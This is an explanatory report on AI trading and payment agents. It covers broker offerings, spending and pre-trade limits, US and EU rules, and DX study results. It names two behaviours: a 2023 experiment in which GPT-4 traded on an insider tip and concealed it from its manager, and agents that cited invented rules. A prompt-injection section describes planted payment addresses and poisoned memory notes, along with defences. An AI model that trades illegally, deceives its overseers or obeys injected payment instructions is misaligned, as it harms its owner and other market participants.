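Robinhood opened its service to outside agents on 27 May 2026. The customer opens a separate account, puts money into it and connects an agent, which can trade only in that account. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools for the agent, including ones to fetch quotes, place orders and cancel them. None could withdraw or transfer money.

If the agent doesn't borrow, the most it can lose by trading is the amount in that account. In one agent agreement, Robinhood advises customers not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose. This is a better rule than depositing what the agent might invest profitably, because the live tests give little reason to expect a profit.

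An agent with a separate account may still be able to trade without anyone's approval. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default for the agents built into its app. Inskip found that they are off by default for outside agents, and that owners can turn them on only if the setting has reached their account.

Interactive Brokers added its own version, Autonomous Trading, on 21 October and describes it in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. The agent trades inside an "AI Partition", a section of the customer's account that holds only cash the customer has moved there and whatever the agent buys with it. To qualify, a customer must make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks while still approving every order. This gives the customer some experience of the agent's mistakes, although ten trades are far too few to show whether it makes money.

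In an experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth, models were fairly good at choosing the direction of a trade but poor at choosing its size, which is another reason for a person to decide how much the agent gets. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Elm showed four models historical newspaper front pages and asked them to trade on the news. Claude beat human players in 76% of sessions, but the models' average positions in shares were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of 8.3% would wipe out the account.

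### When an agent can trade and move money

Public (2026) advertised that its agents could monitor markets, move money and automate trades. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a set of transactions for the customer to confirm. These can include money transfers as well as trades. Once the customer activates them, Public carries them out without further notice or confirmation until the customer or Public stops them.

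If the model only translates a customer's instructions into fixed rules, the system is closer to a conventional trading program than to a trading agent. It still carries much of an agent's financial risk, because a badly translated rule can keep moving money for weeks.

Sources disagree about whether brokers let agents move money. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports on a study of launches at ten brokers and platforms, including Public. The study concluded that none of the launches allowed an agent to deposit, withdraw or move client money. Public's agreement contradicts this, and it is better evidence of what Public's customers authorise. But the agreement doesn't specify where transfers can go. Moving money between a customer's own accounts is much less dangerous than paying a stranger, so a customer should find out which destinations Public allows before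 activating an agent.

### Holding the keys to a wallet

A private key is a secret number that controls a crypto wallet. The network accepts any transfer signed with it, and doesn't check whether the signer is the owner, an agent or a thief. An agent with an ordinary wallet's key can therefore send the entire balance to anyone. If somebody copies the key, the owner can't cancel it as they would a password. They have to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

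Coinbase introduced wallets designed for agents in February 2026. The keys stay on Coinbase's systems, so the model can't reveal them, and the agent requests a signature to trade or pay. The owner can cap the amount per transaction and per session, but within those caps the agent can do much the same as if it held the keys.

A wallet doesn't have to give an agent this much power. If the agent only needs to trade, it is better to use a vault like those in the DX event, where only the owner can withdraw money.

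### Why Schwab and JPMorgan block outside agents

All of these restrictions depend on the agent connecting the way the firm intended. An agent that logs in through a web browser with the customer's password looks like the customer and may be able to do everything the customer can, including withdraw money. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link browser-based agents give them "full control of your account, without any controls or limits".

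Bill Pan reports in The Epoch Times that Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on 14 October 2026 that the broker was blocking unauthorised agents that try to log in for clients. A day earlier, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. He also warned that customers who give an agent access to their accounts take on liability.

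Neither firm has rejected AI altogether. Schwab plans its own MCP servers that would let an outside model retrieve balances and research but not move money. Inskip also notes that community-built servers already connect agents to Schwab's official trading interface, though Schwab hasn't endorsed any of them. Blocking unauthorised logins may therefore not stop every outside agent from trading at Schwab.

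The policy inconveniences customers who want an agent to do more, but the security argument for it is strong, because a firm can't apply special limits to an agent it can't distinguish from the customer.

### Who closes the profit loop

If trading and payment run through separate accounts, a person has to move money between them to complete the profit loop. Robinhood, for example, offers both a trading account and a credit card for agents. The same agent can use both, but through separate connections. If the agent makes $200 on a share, it can't use that money to pay the card bill until the owner transfers it out of the trading account.

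That transfer gives the owner a regular chance to review the results and decide whether the agent should continue. Automating the transfer removes that chance.

However, separate accounts don't limit the agent's spending to its profits. The card draws on the owner's credit, so the agent could lose money on shares every day and still make purchases up to the card limit. The owner needs a limit on each account.

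A crypto wallet alone is enough to close the profit loop, because an agent can both trade and make payments from it. The agent might sell a token for a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value (usually one dollar), and use the stablecoin to pay for data a few seconds later. A brokerage account would also be enough if the agent could pay other people from it.

One way to check an arrangement is to follow a dollar of profit from the sale of an asset to a payment outside the owner's accounts. If every step can happen without a person, the agent can close the loop, even if the money passes through several accounts.

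### Cards, x402 and signed mandates

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a virtual card, which has its own number and can be deleted without replacing the owner's main card. According to Fortune (2026), Robinhood and the payment companies Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for agents. Under the rules in Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent fetches the card number at checkout, and the owner must either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit.

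An agent with a monthly limit of $1,000 could spend all of it on one mistaken purchase in the first minute of the month. Robinhood's page describes no separate cap for each purchase, so an owner worried about this can approve purchases individually or keep the monthly limit low.

Some newer systems don't give the agent a card number. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* describes Stripe's payment tokens, which let an agent use a buyer's saved payment method without seeing the card details. Mastercard's tokens for agents allow payments only within set boundaries.

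Cards are poorly suited to very small payments, because the processing fee can be larger than the purchase. Coinbase developed x402 for payments of this kind. Suppose an agent requests a price history that costs one cent:

1. The website replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", together with the price, the currency and the address to pay.
2. The agent's wallet software checks the amount and signs a payment for it.
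3. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The website, or a service working for it, checks the signature, collects the cent and sends the data.

The agent can buy from a website in a few seconds without an account there. But a faulty agent can repeat a small purchase very quickly. At one cent each, 10,000 requests cost $100, and a cap of $1 per payment would allow them all, so only a cap on total spending would stop them.

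The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to let a seller or bank check that the owner authorised a purchase. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the owner has agreed to. A cryptographic signature lets others check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. In the original version, an owner who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. An owner who will be away can sign one in advance with conditions, such as "buy this data subscription if it costs less than $40".

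A mandate with loose conditions gives the owner little protection. For example, a mandate to "buy whatever data it needs" lets the agent make almost any data purchase. AP2 also can't check whether a product is worth its price. It does record what the owner agreed to, which is useful in a dispute, and software can reject purchases that fall outside the conditions.

AP2 and x402 can work together, since a mandate records permission and x402 carries out the payment. Neither replaces a limit on the account.

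### Setting the spending limit

The card, account or wallet must enforce the spending limit. Stating the limit in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may overlook it, as the DX test with the fee sentence suggests.

A sound limit has several parts, because each covers a different failure:

- A cap per payment stops a single large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point.
- A cap per day stops a long series of small payments. It should cover any 24-hour period, since an agent with a cap that resets at midnight could spend two days' allowance within a few minutes.
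- A list of approved payees stops payments to strangers. The agent must not be able to edit the list. A large online marketplace is a poor choice for it, because almost anyone can sell there.
- A small, separately funded balance limits the total loss if the other controls fail. The owner should top it up by hand.
- Trading profits should move to an account the agent can't reach, which keeps a successful month from increasing the amount at risk.

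With these controls, the most an agent can lose through payments before someone notices is roughly:

maximum loss = the smaller of (balance) and (daily cap × days until someone notices)

If an agent has a $500 balance and a $100 daily cap, and its owner checks every three days, it can spend at most $300 between checks. If the owner goes away for two weeks, it can spend the full $500.

The cap should also stay the same when profits rise, even though the earnings may seem like extra money, because a profit today can be followed by a loss tomorrow. Suppose an owner has $10,000 and the agent trades for four days. One version of the agent can spend up to $100 a day, while the other can spend each day's profit. Both spend the full amount allowed.

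| Day | Trading result | Spending with a fixed cap | Spending whatever it earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$50 | $100 | $50 |
| 2 | +$400 | $100 | $400 |
| 3 | +$3,000 | $100 | $3,000 |
| 4 | −$2,500 | $100 | $0 |
| Total | +$950 | $400 | $3,450 |

The trades make $950 in both cases. The owner finishes with $10,550 under the fixed cap but $7,500 under the other rule, because under that rule the agent spends the third day's profit before the loss.

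The earnings rule also favours large bets. Imagine an agent with no skill that wins or loses $1,000 each day with equal probability. Its trades make nothing on average, but it can spend $1,000 after each win and repays nothing after a loss. Over ten days it would spend $5,000 on average, all of it the owner's capital. Requiring the agent to make up earlier losses before spending again would reduce the average to about $2,080. The fixed cap would limit spending to $1,000, however lucky the agent was.

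A fixed cap can still be too high. At $100 a day, an agent could spend $36,500 in a year, more than three times the capital in this example. The owner should set the cap slightly above the actual price of the data and computing the agent needs, to allow for variation. If the agent later has a good reason to spend more, a person can review its record and raise the cap.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

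Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent that controlled a crypto wallet and posted on the social network X. In February 2026, a stranger asked it for 4 SOL (roughly $300 in the Solana network's currency). The agent meant to send a tip of about that size but instead sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR, a memecoin named after it.

Estimates of the tokens' value at the time ranged from about $250,000 to $450,000. The recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price for such a large sale. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, attributed the mistake to a restart that left the agent without an accurate record of what its wallet held.

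A cap of $500 per payment would have allowed the intended tip and rejected the actual transfer. Even if the agent had tried again with smaller amounts, a daily cap of the same size would have limited the first day's loss to $500. At the lower estimate of the tokens' value, the caps would have protected at least $249,500, or 99.8% of the holding.

The wallet would have had to calculate the dollar value itself, from a price the agent couldn't change. A model that is wrong about how many tokens it has may also be wrong about what they are worth. The quoted price of a thinly traded token can be unreliable, so it would be sensible to cap the number of tokens as well.

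A list of approved payees would have helped little, since the agent was supposed to tip strangers. A separate wallet with a few hundred dollars would have worked well, because the agent could have emptied it without touching the main holding.

### False instructions and payments that nobody can reverse

Lobstar Wilde made its mistake without an attacker taking over its wallet. Attackers can also make an agent send money through prompt injection, which means placing false instructions in text that the model will read. This works because the model doesn't always distinguish its owner's instructions from the other text in its prompt.

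An agent might open an invoice with a new payment address for the supplier. The address could be genuine, or an attacker could have put it there. A news page could contain instructions for any agent reading it to move its money to a "safe" wallet. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, because the agent already has permission to pay.

False information in an agent's memory can be harder to trace. Many agents save notes and read them in later cycles. If an agent saves the false payment address as a fact about the supplier, it may send money there days later, when the original invoice is no longer in its prompt. The payment would then look routine, both to the model and to someone reading its latest reasoning. Deleting the invoice wouldn't help unless the owner also corrected the saved note.

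A more capable model may recognise more of these tricks, but an owner shouldn't rely on it to recognise them all. It is safer to assume the model will occasionally believe a false instruction, and to keep the damage small when it does. The payment software should take addresses only from an approved list, never from a document or the agent's notes. Only a person should be able to add an address, after checking it with the supplier through a separate channel. It also helps to split the work between agents, so that the one that reads web pages has no payment tool.

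How much the owner loses also depends on whether anyone can reverse the payment. A cardholder can report a fraudulent purchase and may get the money back. A mistaken share trade is usually final, as Public's agreement makes clear, but the customer still owns the shares and can sell them, losing the spread and any fall in price. After a mistaken crypto transfer, the owner has nothing left to sell, and no bank can recall the money. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, but a thief may exchange them first.

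For this reason, an agent that pays in crypto should have lower caps than one that pays by card. The wallet can also notify the owner and wait 24 hours before sending any payment to a new address or above a certain amount, so that the owner has time to cancel it. That delay would be too long for buying data through x402, but those payments are usually below the threshold.

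## Setting trading limits that the model cannot override

An agent that can't make payments can still lose its owner's money by trading. It might put the whole account into one token, or repeat a mistaken order until the cash runs out. Pre-trade controls guard against this by automatically checking each order. Like spending limits, they have to run where the model can't change them, either in the software that sends the orders or at the broker.

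### What each control stops

The settings in this table are illustrations for a $10,000 account. The right numbers depend on the strategy.

| Control | Example setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above $2,000 | A misplaced decimal point, or a number of dollars entered as a number of shares |
| Price band | No order priced more than 2% from the market | Buying far above the going price when few people are selling |
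| Position cap | No more than $5,000 in one asset | Small orders that add up to one large bet |
| Leverage cap | All positions together worth at most twice the account | Liquidation after a moderate price move |
| Order rate | At most 10 orders an hour | A faulty loop, or trading so often that fees exceed any gain |
| Daily loss | No new positions after losing $300 in 24 hours | A bad strategy that keeps running |
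| Permitted instruments | Only 20 named shares | Options the owner doesn't understand, or tokens with hardly any buyers |
| Duplicate orders | No identical order within 60 seconds | A second purchase after the confirmation of the first went missing |

An order-size limit does little on its own. Under the settings above, an agent could send ten $2,000 orders in an hour and end up with $20,000 of one share. The position cap would stop it at the third order, provided the software counts pending orders as well as shares already held. ESMA (2026), the European Union's financial markets regulator, similarly says that when software splits a large order into pieces, firms should check the total as well as each piece, partly because a faulty program may keep sending pieces after it has reached the intended amount.

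A market order has no price to check, so the software can turn it into a limit order at the edge of the price band. Duplicate orders are harder to recognise, since an agent may have a good reason to buy the same amount twice. Giving each decision its own reference number helps the software tell a new decision from a repeat. Runaway orders are rare, but they nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

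The daily loss should include losses on positions the agent still holds. Otherwise an agent could avoid the limit by never selling anything that has fallen. The limit still can't guarantee a maximum loss, because a price can jump past the level that triggers it before anyone trades.

Most of these controls should apply only to orders that increase risk. If an agent reaches its daily loss limit while it holds 100 shares that are falling in price, a ban on all orders would stop it from selling them. The software should let it sell some or all of the 100 shares but no more, because selling 150 would leave it betting that the price will fall.

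A limit that the model cannot override can still be useless if it is set too high. In the DX event, Barton and colleagues enforced a maximum trade size and a maximum slippage outside the model. Owners could set the maximum trade size anywhere from 5% to 100% and the maximum slippage anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Limits set at the top of both ranges would have stopped almost no trades.

### What American and European rules require

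Brokers already have to run many of these checks. In 2010, the SEC, the main American securities regulator, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers such access.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, that fall outside suitable price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. It must also block orders for securities the customer isn't allowed to trade and keep unauthorised people out of the system. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

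The broker sets the numerical limits. The rule itself does not specify a daily loss limit or a leverage cap, although a credit threshold can have a similar effect.

For the owner of an agent, the most useful part of the SEC's market access rule is the requirement that financial checks stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer, but never the financial ones. Similarly, in a private account, only the person who can lose the money should be able to raise the limits.

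The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading or give clients direct access to a trading venue. Article 15 requires price bands, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and a limit on the number of messages a firm can send. The price bands must apply to single orders and over a period of time, which catches a series of orders that each look reasonable. Firms must also limit how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically.

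RTS 6 also requires a firm to set limits on a new algorithm before using it. These cover the number of instruments and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. The European Commission wants the limits to be cautious even if the algorithm has worked well somewhere else. An owner can do the same by starting a new agent with small limits and raising them by hand.

### What ESMA expects of firms that use AI

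ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading, published on 26 February 2026, isn't binding but sets out what national supervisors should look for. It follows a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which ESMA began after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had the controls, but at some firms they were poorly set up or managed.

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, mentions AI, so ESMA explains in its briefing how the existing duties apply to it. ESMA says that when a firm sets its limits, it should consider the full range of signals its systems might act on and whether they use non-deterministic technology, such as generative AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

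Barton and colleagues gave language models the same trading situations three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. One sensible trade in a test is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do next time, so the limits have to keep trading safe whatever order the model writes.

ESMA also expects firms to retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour, including retraining. Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. By ESMA's standard, even moving the fee sentence in the DX prompt would call for a new test, and so would a new version of the model. An owner who rents a model from an AI company may not control when the version changes.

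Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In a related DX test, Barton and colleagues swapped the names of tokens but kept the market data the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited only market data.

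The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, but the trader can continue after a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order. RTS 6 requires firms to use hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

For a trading agent, a soft block is useful only if the warning goes to a person. A model can resubmit an order in seconds, so a step that makes a human trader stop and think would hardly slow it down.

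The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the Act doesn't treat AI in trading as high-risk, so its lighter requirements apply. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

### Whether a customer's own agent is covered

Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 impose duties on firms, so a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account doesn't have to comply with them. The customer's orders will often pass through a firm's checks anyway, but those checks have a different purpose from the customer's own limits.

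In the United States, the broker that provides access to the exchange must check each order, whether a person or an agent wrote it. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes the aim of these checks as protecting the broker's finances, other market participants and the financial system. An agent can lose $10,000 of its owner's cash through a series of ordinary orders without crossing any threshold set for that purpose.

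The EU has specific rules for direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to a trading venue under a firm's trading code. *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, the part of MiFID II that RTS 6 supplements, requires firms that offer this access to have effective controls. The RTS 6 chapter *Direct Electronic Access* requires them to have policies and procedures for their clients' trading. If the client isn't an investment firm, ESMA holds the provider solely responsible for compliance. Only the provider may change its checks, which must be separate from any the client runs.

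Retail connections don't necessarily work this way, because the broker may process the order before sending it on. ESMA considers a firm that executes orders from another market participant's algorithm to be engaged in algorithmic trading itself. A broad reading of this could cover a broker that executes orders from customers' agents. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. Until a regulator settles the question, customers shouldn't assume that their broker has applied RTS 6 to their agent.

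Having a person confirm each order may not exempt a firm from the rules either. An industry guide from FIA (2022), a trade association for derivatives markets, excluded arrangements in which someone at the client steps in before the order goes out. ESMA has more recently taken the view that such approval makes no difference if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. Software that only points out an opportunity and leaves every detail of the order to a person still falls outside the definition.

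An agent that trades tokens straight from a wallet may have no broker. The DX vaults worked like this, so the platform had to write its own limits.

### How two fleets of agents used leverage

DX Research Group's September 2026 study covers the DX event and DXAP, a later platform where users created their own agents. It is the largest public record of how trading agents behave within limits set by others.

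| | DX event | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 vaults | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly simulated, with $10,000 per account |
| Result | 16.2% of vaults made a profit, and the median vault lost about half its money | The fleet lost about $217,000 by 26 July |

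Neither fleet had a trading edge. Over four days in August, 41% of the DXAP agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary accounts on the exchange Hyperliquid. That fleet would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

Barton and colleagues run both platforms and analysed their own data, and the study hasn't been peer reviewed. But they report results that reflect badly on their product, which makes it less likely that they chose the findings to sell it. Most DXAP trades were simulated, which is a bigger problem because the simulation left out slippage and funding costs and liquidated positions late. Nearly all the active agents used one model, Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus, so other models might behave differently.

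The clearest finding is that median leverage did not change with volatility. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5x in every group, even though prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest.

Results got worse as volatility rose. The exchange simulation liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. The median loss grew from 10.6 to 98.2 basis points, and most groups in between followed the same pattern. Results still worsened with volatility after the researchers removed the liquidations, so liquidations alone don't explain the pattern.

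The agents seem to have taken their leverage from their owners' settings. Each step up the five-step risk slider added about 0.4 to the leverage, and when an owner gave a leverage figure in the written strategy, the agent followed it closely. Few agents adjusted the figure to the market.

The software also steered them towards volatile coins. It showed each agent a list of nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Those nine attracted 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, got 1.75 times as many purchases as the fourth, which wasn't. An owner who caps leverage should therefore also check which assets the software shows the model.

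Liquidations were 3.2% of closed positions but made up 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at the maximum, though these agents held only about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. These counts are small, but a platform might be able to identify many of its riskiest agents from their settings, before the first trade.

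### Two attempts to reduce the risk

The researchers tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate their liquidation distance, which is how far the price can move against a position before the exchange closes it. This is reasonable, since a trader who has just written "a 9% fall would wipe this out" might choose a smaller position.

It didn't work. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, and when they did, their positions were the same size as when they didn't. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. The researchers think agents stated it more often when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

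An automatic exit worked better. The researchers compared each position's actual result with the result of a fixed stop and target, which close a position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result was 39 basis points better with the automatic exit, or about $20 on a $5,000 position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57 basis points. Roughly 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rest came from ordinary positions, many of which had large gains that the agent let disappear.

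Of the 16 exit rules in the study, 11 beat the agents' own exits, but even the best lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, with a margin of error that includes a small profit. Real stops would probably do somewhat worse, because in a fast market they often fill at a worse price than the one set.

A software fault can also leave a position without a stop. During one 48-hour period, this happened to 24 of 35 new positions. The software should send the purchase and its stop as a single instruction, so that the exchange accepts both or neither. If an exchange doesn't support this, the software can immediately close any position whose stop wasn't placed.

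The researchers also tested screening orders after the model wrote them but before they were sent. A small neural network read the order and the market data and flagged the riskiest 10%. It caught 71 of the 205 positions that later ended in liquidation, while a simpler check based on 25 ordinary measurements caught 57. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged orders would not have ended in liquidation, so the check is better for requesting a person's review than for rejecting orders. The researchers call the result provisional.

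### When a slider and a written strategy conflict

On both DX platforms, an owner's written strategy could contradict the sliders. An owner might set trading activity to the lowest level and then write "act on every opportunity".

According to the September study, agents in the DX event mostly followed the slider when it conflicted with the written strategy. At the lowest setting, agents with an insistent strategy traded in 3.95% of cycles, compared with 1.51% for those without one. At 288 cycles a day, that is about 11 trades instead of 4. Both rates were far below the 16.8% for agents at the highest setting. In DXAP, agents routinely followed the written strategy instead and traded much more often than the slider indicated.

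In the group's earlier paper, Barton and colleagues give a slightly different account of the DX event, explaining that the prompt ranked high-priority strategies above the sliders. The two accounts are compatible if the text could increase an agent's activity without removing the slider's influence. Either way, the sliders only guided the model, so an owner who chose the lowest setting had no guarantee of few trades.

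More precise wording in the prompt didn't reliably fix this kind of problem. Before the DX event, the team told agents the minimum share of cycles to spend only observing. The agents treated these minimums as targets, and those at the highest activity setting traded less than those at the middle one. The phrase "allocate up to 33%" also led some agents to aim for exactly a third in each token and to keep trading to maintain it.

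Agents also invented rules. In one round of tests, they cited a nonexistent rule, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The team reduced this to 3% by removing wording that sounded like law and telling the model that its past decisions weren't precedents. An instruction may still influence an agent after it is deleted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later.

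Structured settings do have advantages. In the DX event, 41% of the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy form but never the chat made a profit. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to pick winners. Owners chose these approaches themselves, so the careful ones may have done better for other reasons.

A platform can avoid the conflict by separating preferences from limits. A preference for "active trading" can go into the prompt, where the model's other inputs can outweigh it. If the owner wants at most four trades a day, ordinary software should count the trades and reject the fifth.

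### Scaling the position to volatility

The DXAP figures show why a fixed leverage cap isn't enough. Suppose an agent uses all of a $10,000 account at 5 times leverage to hold a $50,000 position. In the calmest group, the price typically moved 0.308% in an hour, which would change the account by $154. In the most volatile group, it typically moved 1.752%, which would change the account by $876.

To keep the risk equal, the position has to shrink as volatility rises:

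leverage = 5 × (0.308% / current hourly volatility)

In the most volatile group, this gives 5 × 0.308 / 1.752, or about 0.9, so the agent could hold only $8,790, less than the account's value.

| Hourly volatility | Typical hourly change at 5 times leverage | Leverage for a $154 change | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.308% | $154 | 5.0 | $50,000 |
| 0.492% | $246 | 3.1 | $31,300 |
| 0.703% | $352 | 2.2 | $21,900 |
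| 0.939% | $470 | 1.6 | $16,400 |
| 1.218% | $609 | 1.3 | $12,600 |
| 1.752% | $876 | 0.9 | $8,790 |

The example uses the whole account to keep the arithmetic simple. Median positions in DXAP were between $3,500 and $5,405, so most agents had much less at stake on each trade.

A change of $154 an hour is also more than many owners would want. If hourly moves are independent, the typical daily change is √24, or about 4.9, times the hourly one. On a $10,000 account, that is $754 a day in the calmest group and $4,290 in the most volatile. An owner who wants a typical hourly change of no more than $50 can divide the positions in the last column by about three.

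### Putting the rule in the order path

The software can apply this as a pre-trade control. Instead of asking for a particular leverage, the owner sets a risk budget, which is the typical hourly change the account may have. For all positions together, the rule is:

sum of (position value × hourly volatility) ≤ risk budget

Adding the positions up this way assumes they all lose money at the same time. That is cautious, but cryptocurrencies often fall together.

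When the model writes an order, the software would do the following:

1. Fetch recent prices directly from the exchange and calculate each asset's hourly volatility. It should never take this number from the model.
2. Work out what every position would be worth if the new order and all waiting orders filled.
3. Multiply each position by its volatility and add up the results.
4. Reject the order if the total exceeds the risk budget, or if the positions together exceed a fixed leverage cap.
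5. Attach a stop to any order that passes, and send the two together.

Suppose the budget is $154 and the agent already holds $25,000 of an asset from the calmest group, which uses $77 of the budget. The model then submits an order for $10,000 of a coin from the most volatile group, which would use another $175. The positions would total $35,000, or 3.5 times the account, so a cap of 5 times leverage would allow the order. But the order would exceed the risk budget, which has only $77 left, enough for about $4,400 of the coin.

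Rejecting the order is usually better than reducing it to $4,400, because the model chose the trade based on the full amount, and a smaller trade may not be worth the fees. The software can return the reason for the rejection and let the model decide again. Splitting the order into pieces won't get around the limit, because the check counts the total.

The fixed leverage cap is still necessary. After an unusually quiet day, hourly volatility might be only 0.1%, and the budget alone would allow a $154,000 position, more than 15 times the account's value. Recent volatility also can't predict a sudden announcement. Using the higher of the past day's and the past month's volatility gives some protection against both problems.

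If the price data is missing or out of date, the software should allow only orders that reduce a position. It also needs a rule for positions that were within the budget when the agent opened them but exceed it after volatility rises. Blocking further purchases is the simplest choice. Automatically selling the excess limits the risk sooner, but it adds fees and may mean selling at a bad moment.

In volatile markets, reducing the position is safer than widening the stops to keep ordinary price swings from triggering them. In the DXAP record, wider stops in the most volatile quarter of positions made results worse by about 69 basis points.

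Barton and colleagues recommend that the order tool scale leverage to volatility, though they haven't published a live test of this rule. It should reduce the largest losses, but it can't make a losing strategy profitable.

The agent must have no way to edit or bypass the rule. If it can run code on the computer that stores its limits, it may be able to change them. If it can read the exchange password, it can send orders without going through the check. The safest arrangement is to keep the limits and the password on a separate machine that accepts only proposed orders. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a design for financial research agents, has a similar separation, with a broker connection that allows outside actions only under explicit authority.

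Before giving the agent real money, the owner should send orders that break each limit and confirm that the software rejects them. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before use and after major changes, and to record how often each one triggers. The same record would help a private owner. If a limit blocks orders every day, the prompt is probably leading the agent to attempt trades the owner doesn't want, and raising the limit would be the wrong response.

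## Testing whether a profit goal leads the model to break market rules

Pre-trade controls check the size and price of an order, but not the reason for it. If an agent buys 50 shares because of leaked merger news, the order can pass every check and still be illegal. The owner therefore needs a separate test of whether the agent breaks market rules when doing so would make money.

### Why illegal trades can attract an agent

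Illegal trades can offer the easy profits that competition removes from legal ones. Suppose a share costs $100 and an agent reads a leaked email about a $130 takeover offer due tomorrow. Buying 50 shares would earn about $1,500 with little risk. If the prompt mentions only profit, it contains no reason to refuse the trade. Any fine would come months later and fall on the owner, so it wouldn't affect the account balance the agent sees when deciding.

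This would be insider dealing, which means trading on information that isn't public and would move the price if it were. The information often comes from someone with a duty to keep it secret.

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares and the best bid is $50.00. It posts a bid for 50,000 shares at $49.98, which it doesn't want filled. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $50.05. The agent sells its 1,000 shares at that price and cancels the large bid, making an extra $50 at the buyers' expense. Honest market makers also routinely cancel orders because their quotes go stale, so whether a cancelled order is spoofing depends on why it was placed.

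In tacit collusion, traders can keep prices or profits high by responding to one another's behaviour, without an agreement, false orders or secret information. It is often legal because competition law mostly targets agreements, but it costs other people money in much the same way as a cartel.

A language model may refuse to break market rules, because its training text covers securities law and its developer has probably trained it to avoid crimes. Researchers have tested how reliably models refuse to engage in insider dealing and collusion. There is much less evidence on spoofing.

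### The 2023 experiment with GPT-4

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn devised the best-known test in 2023, in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, play Alpha, an AI investment manager at a simulated firm. Alpha was under pressure to perform and received an insider tip that company policy barred it from using. If it traded, its manager asked why, which gave it an opportunity to lie.

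*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4 traded on the insider tip and then avoided disclosing it, although no instruction told it to lie. The probability of the trade changed substantially between prompts that encouraged profit and prompts that strongly discouraged insider trading, even though the opportunity and the pressure stayed the same.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the agents a customer might connect today. The scenario is still useful because other researchers can rerun it on newer models.

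### The same tip with newer models

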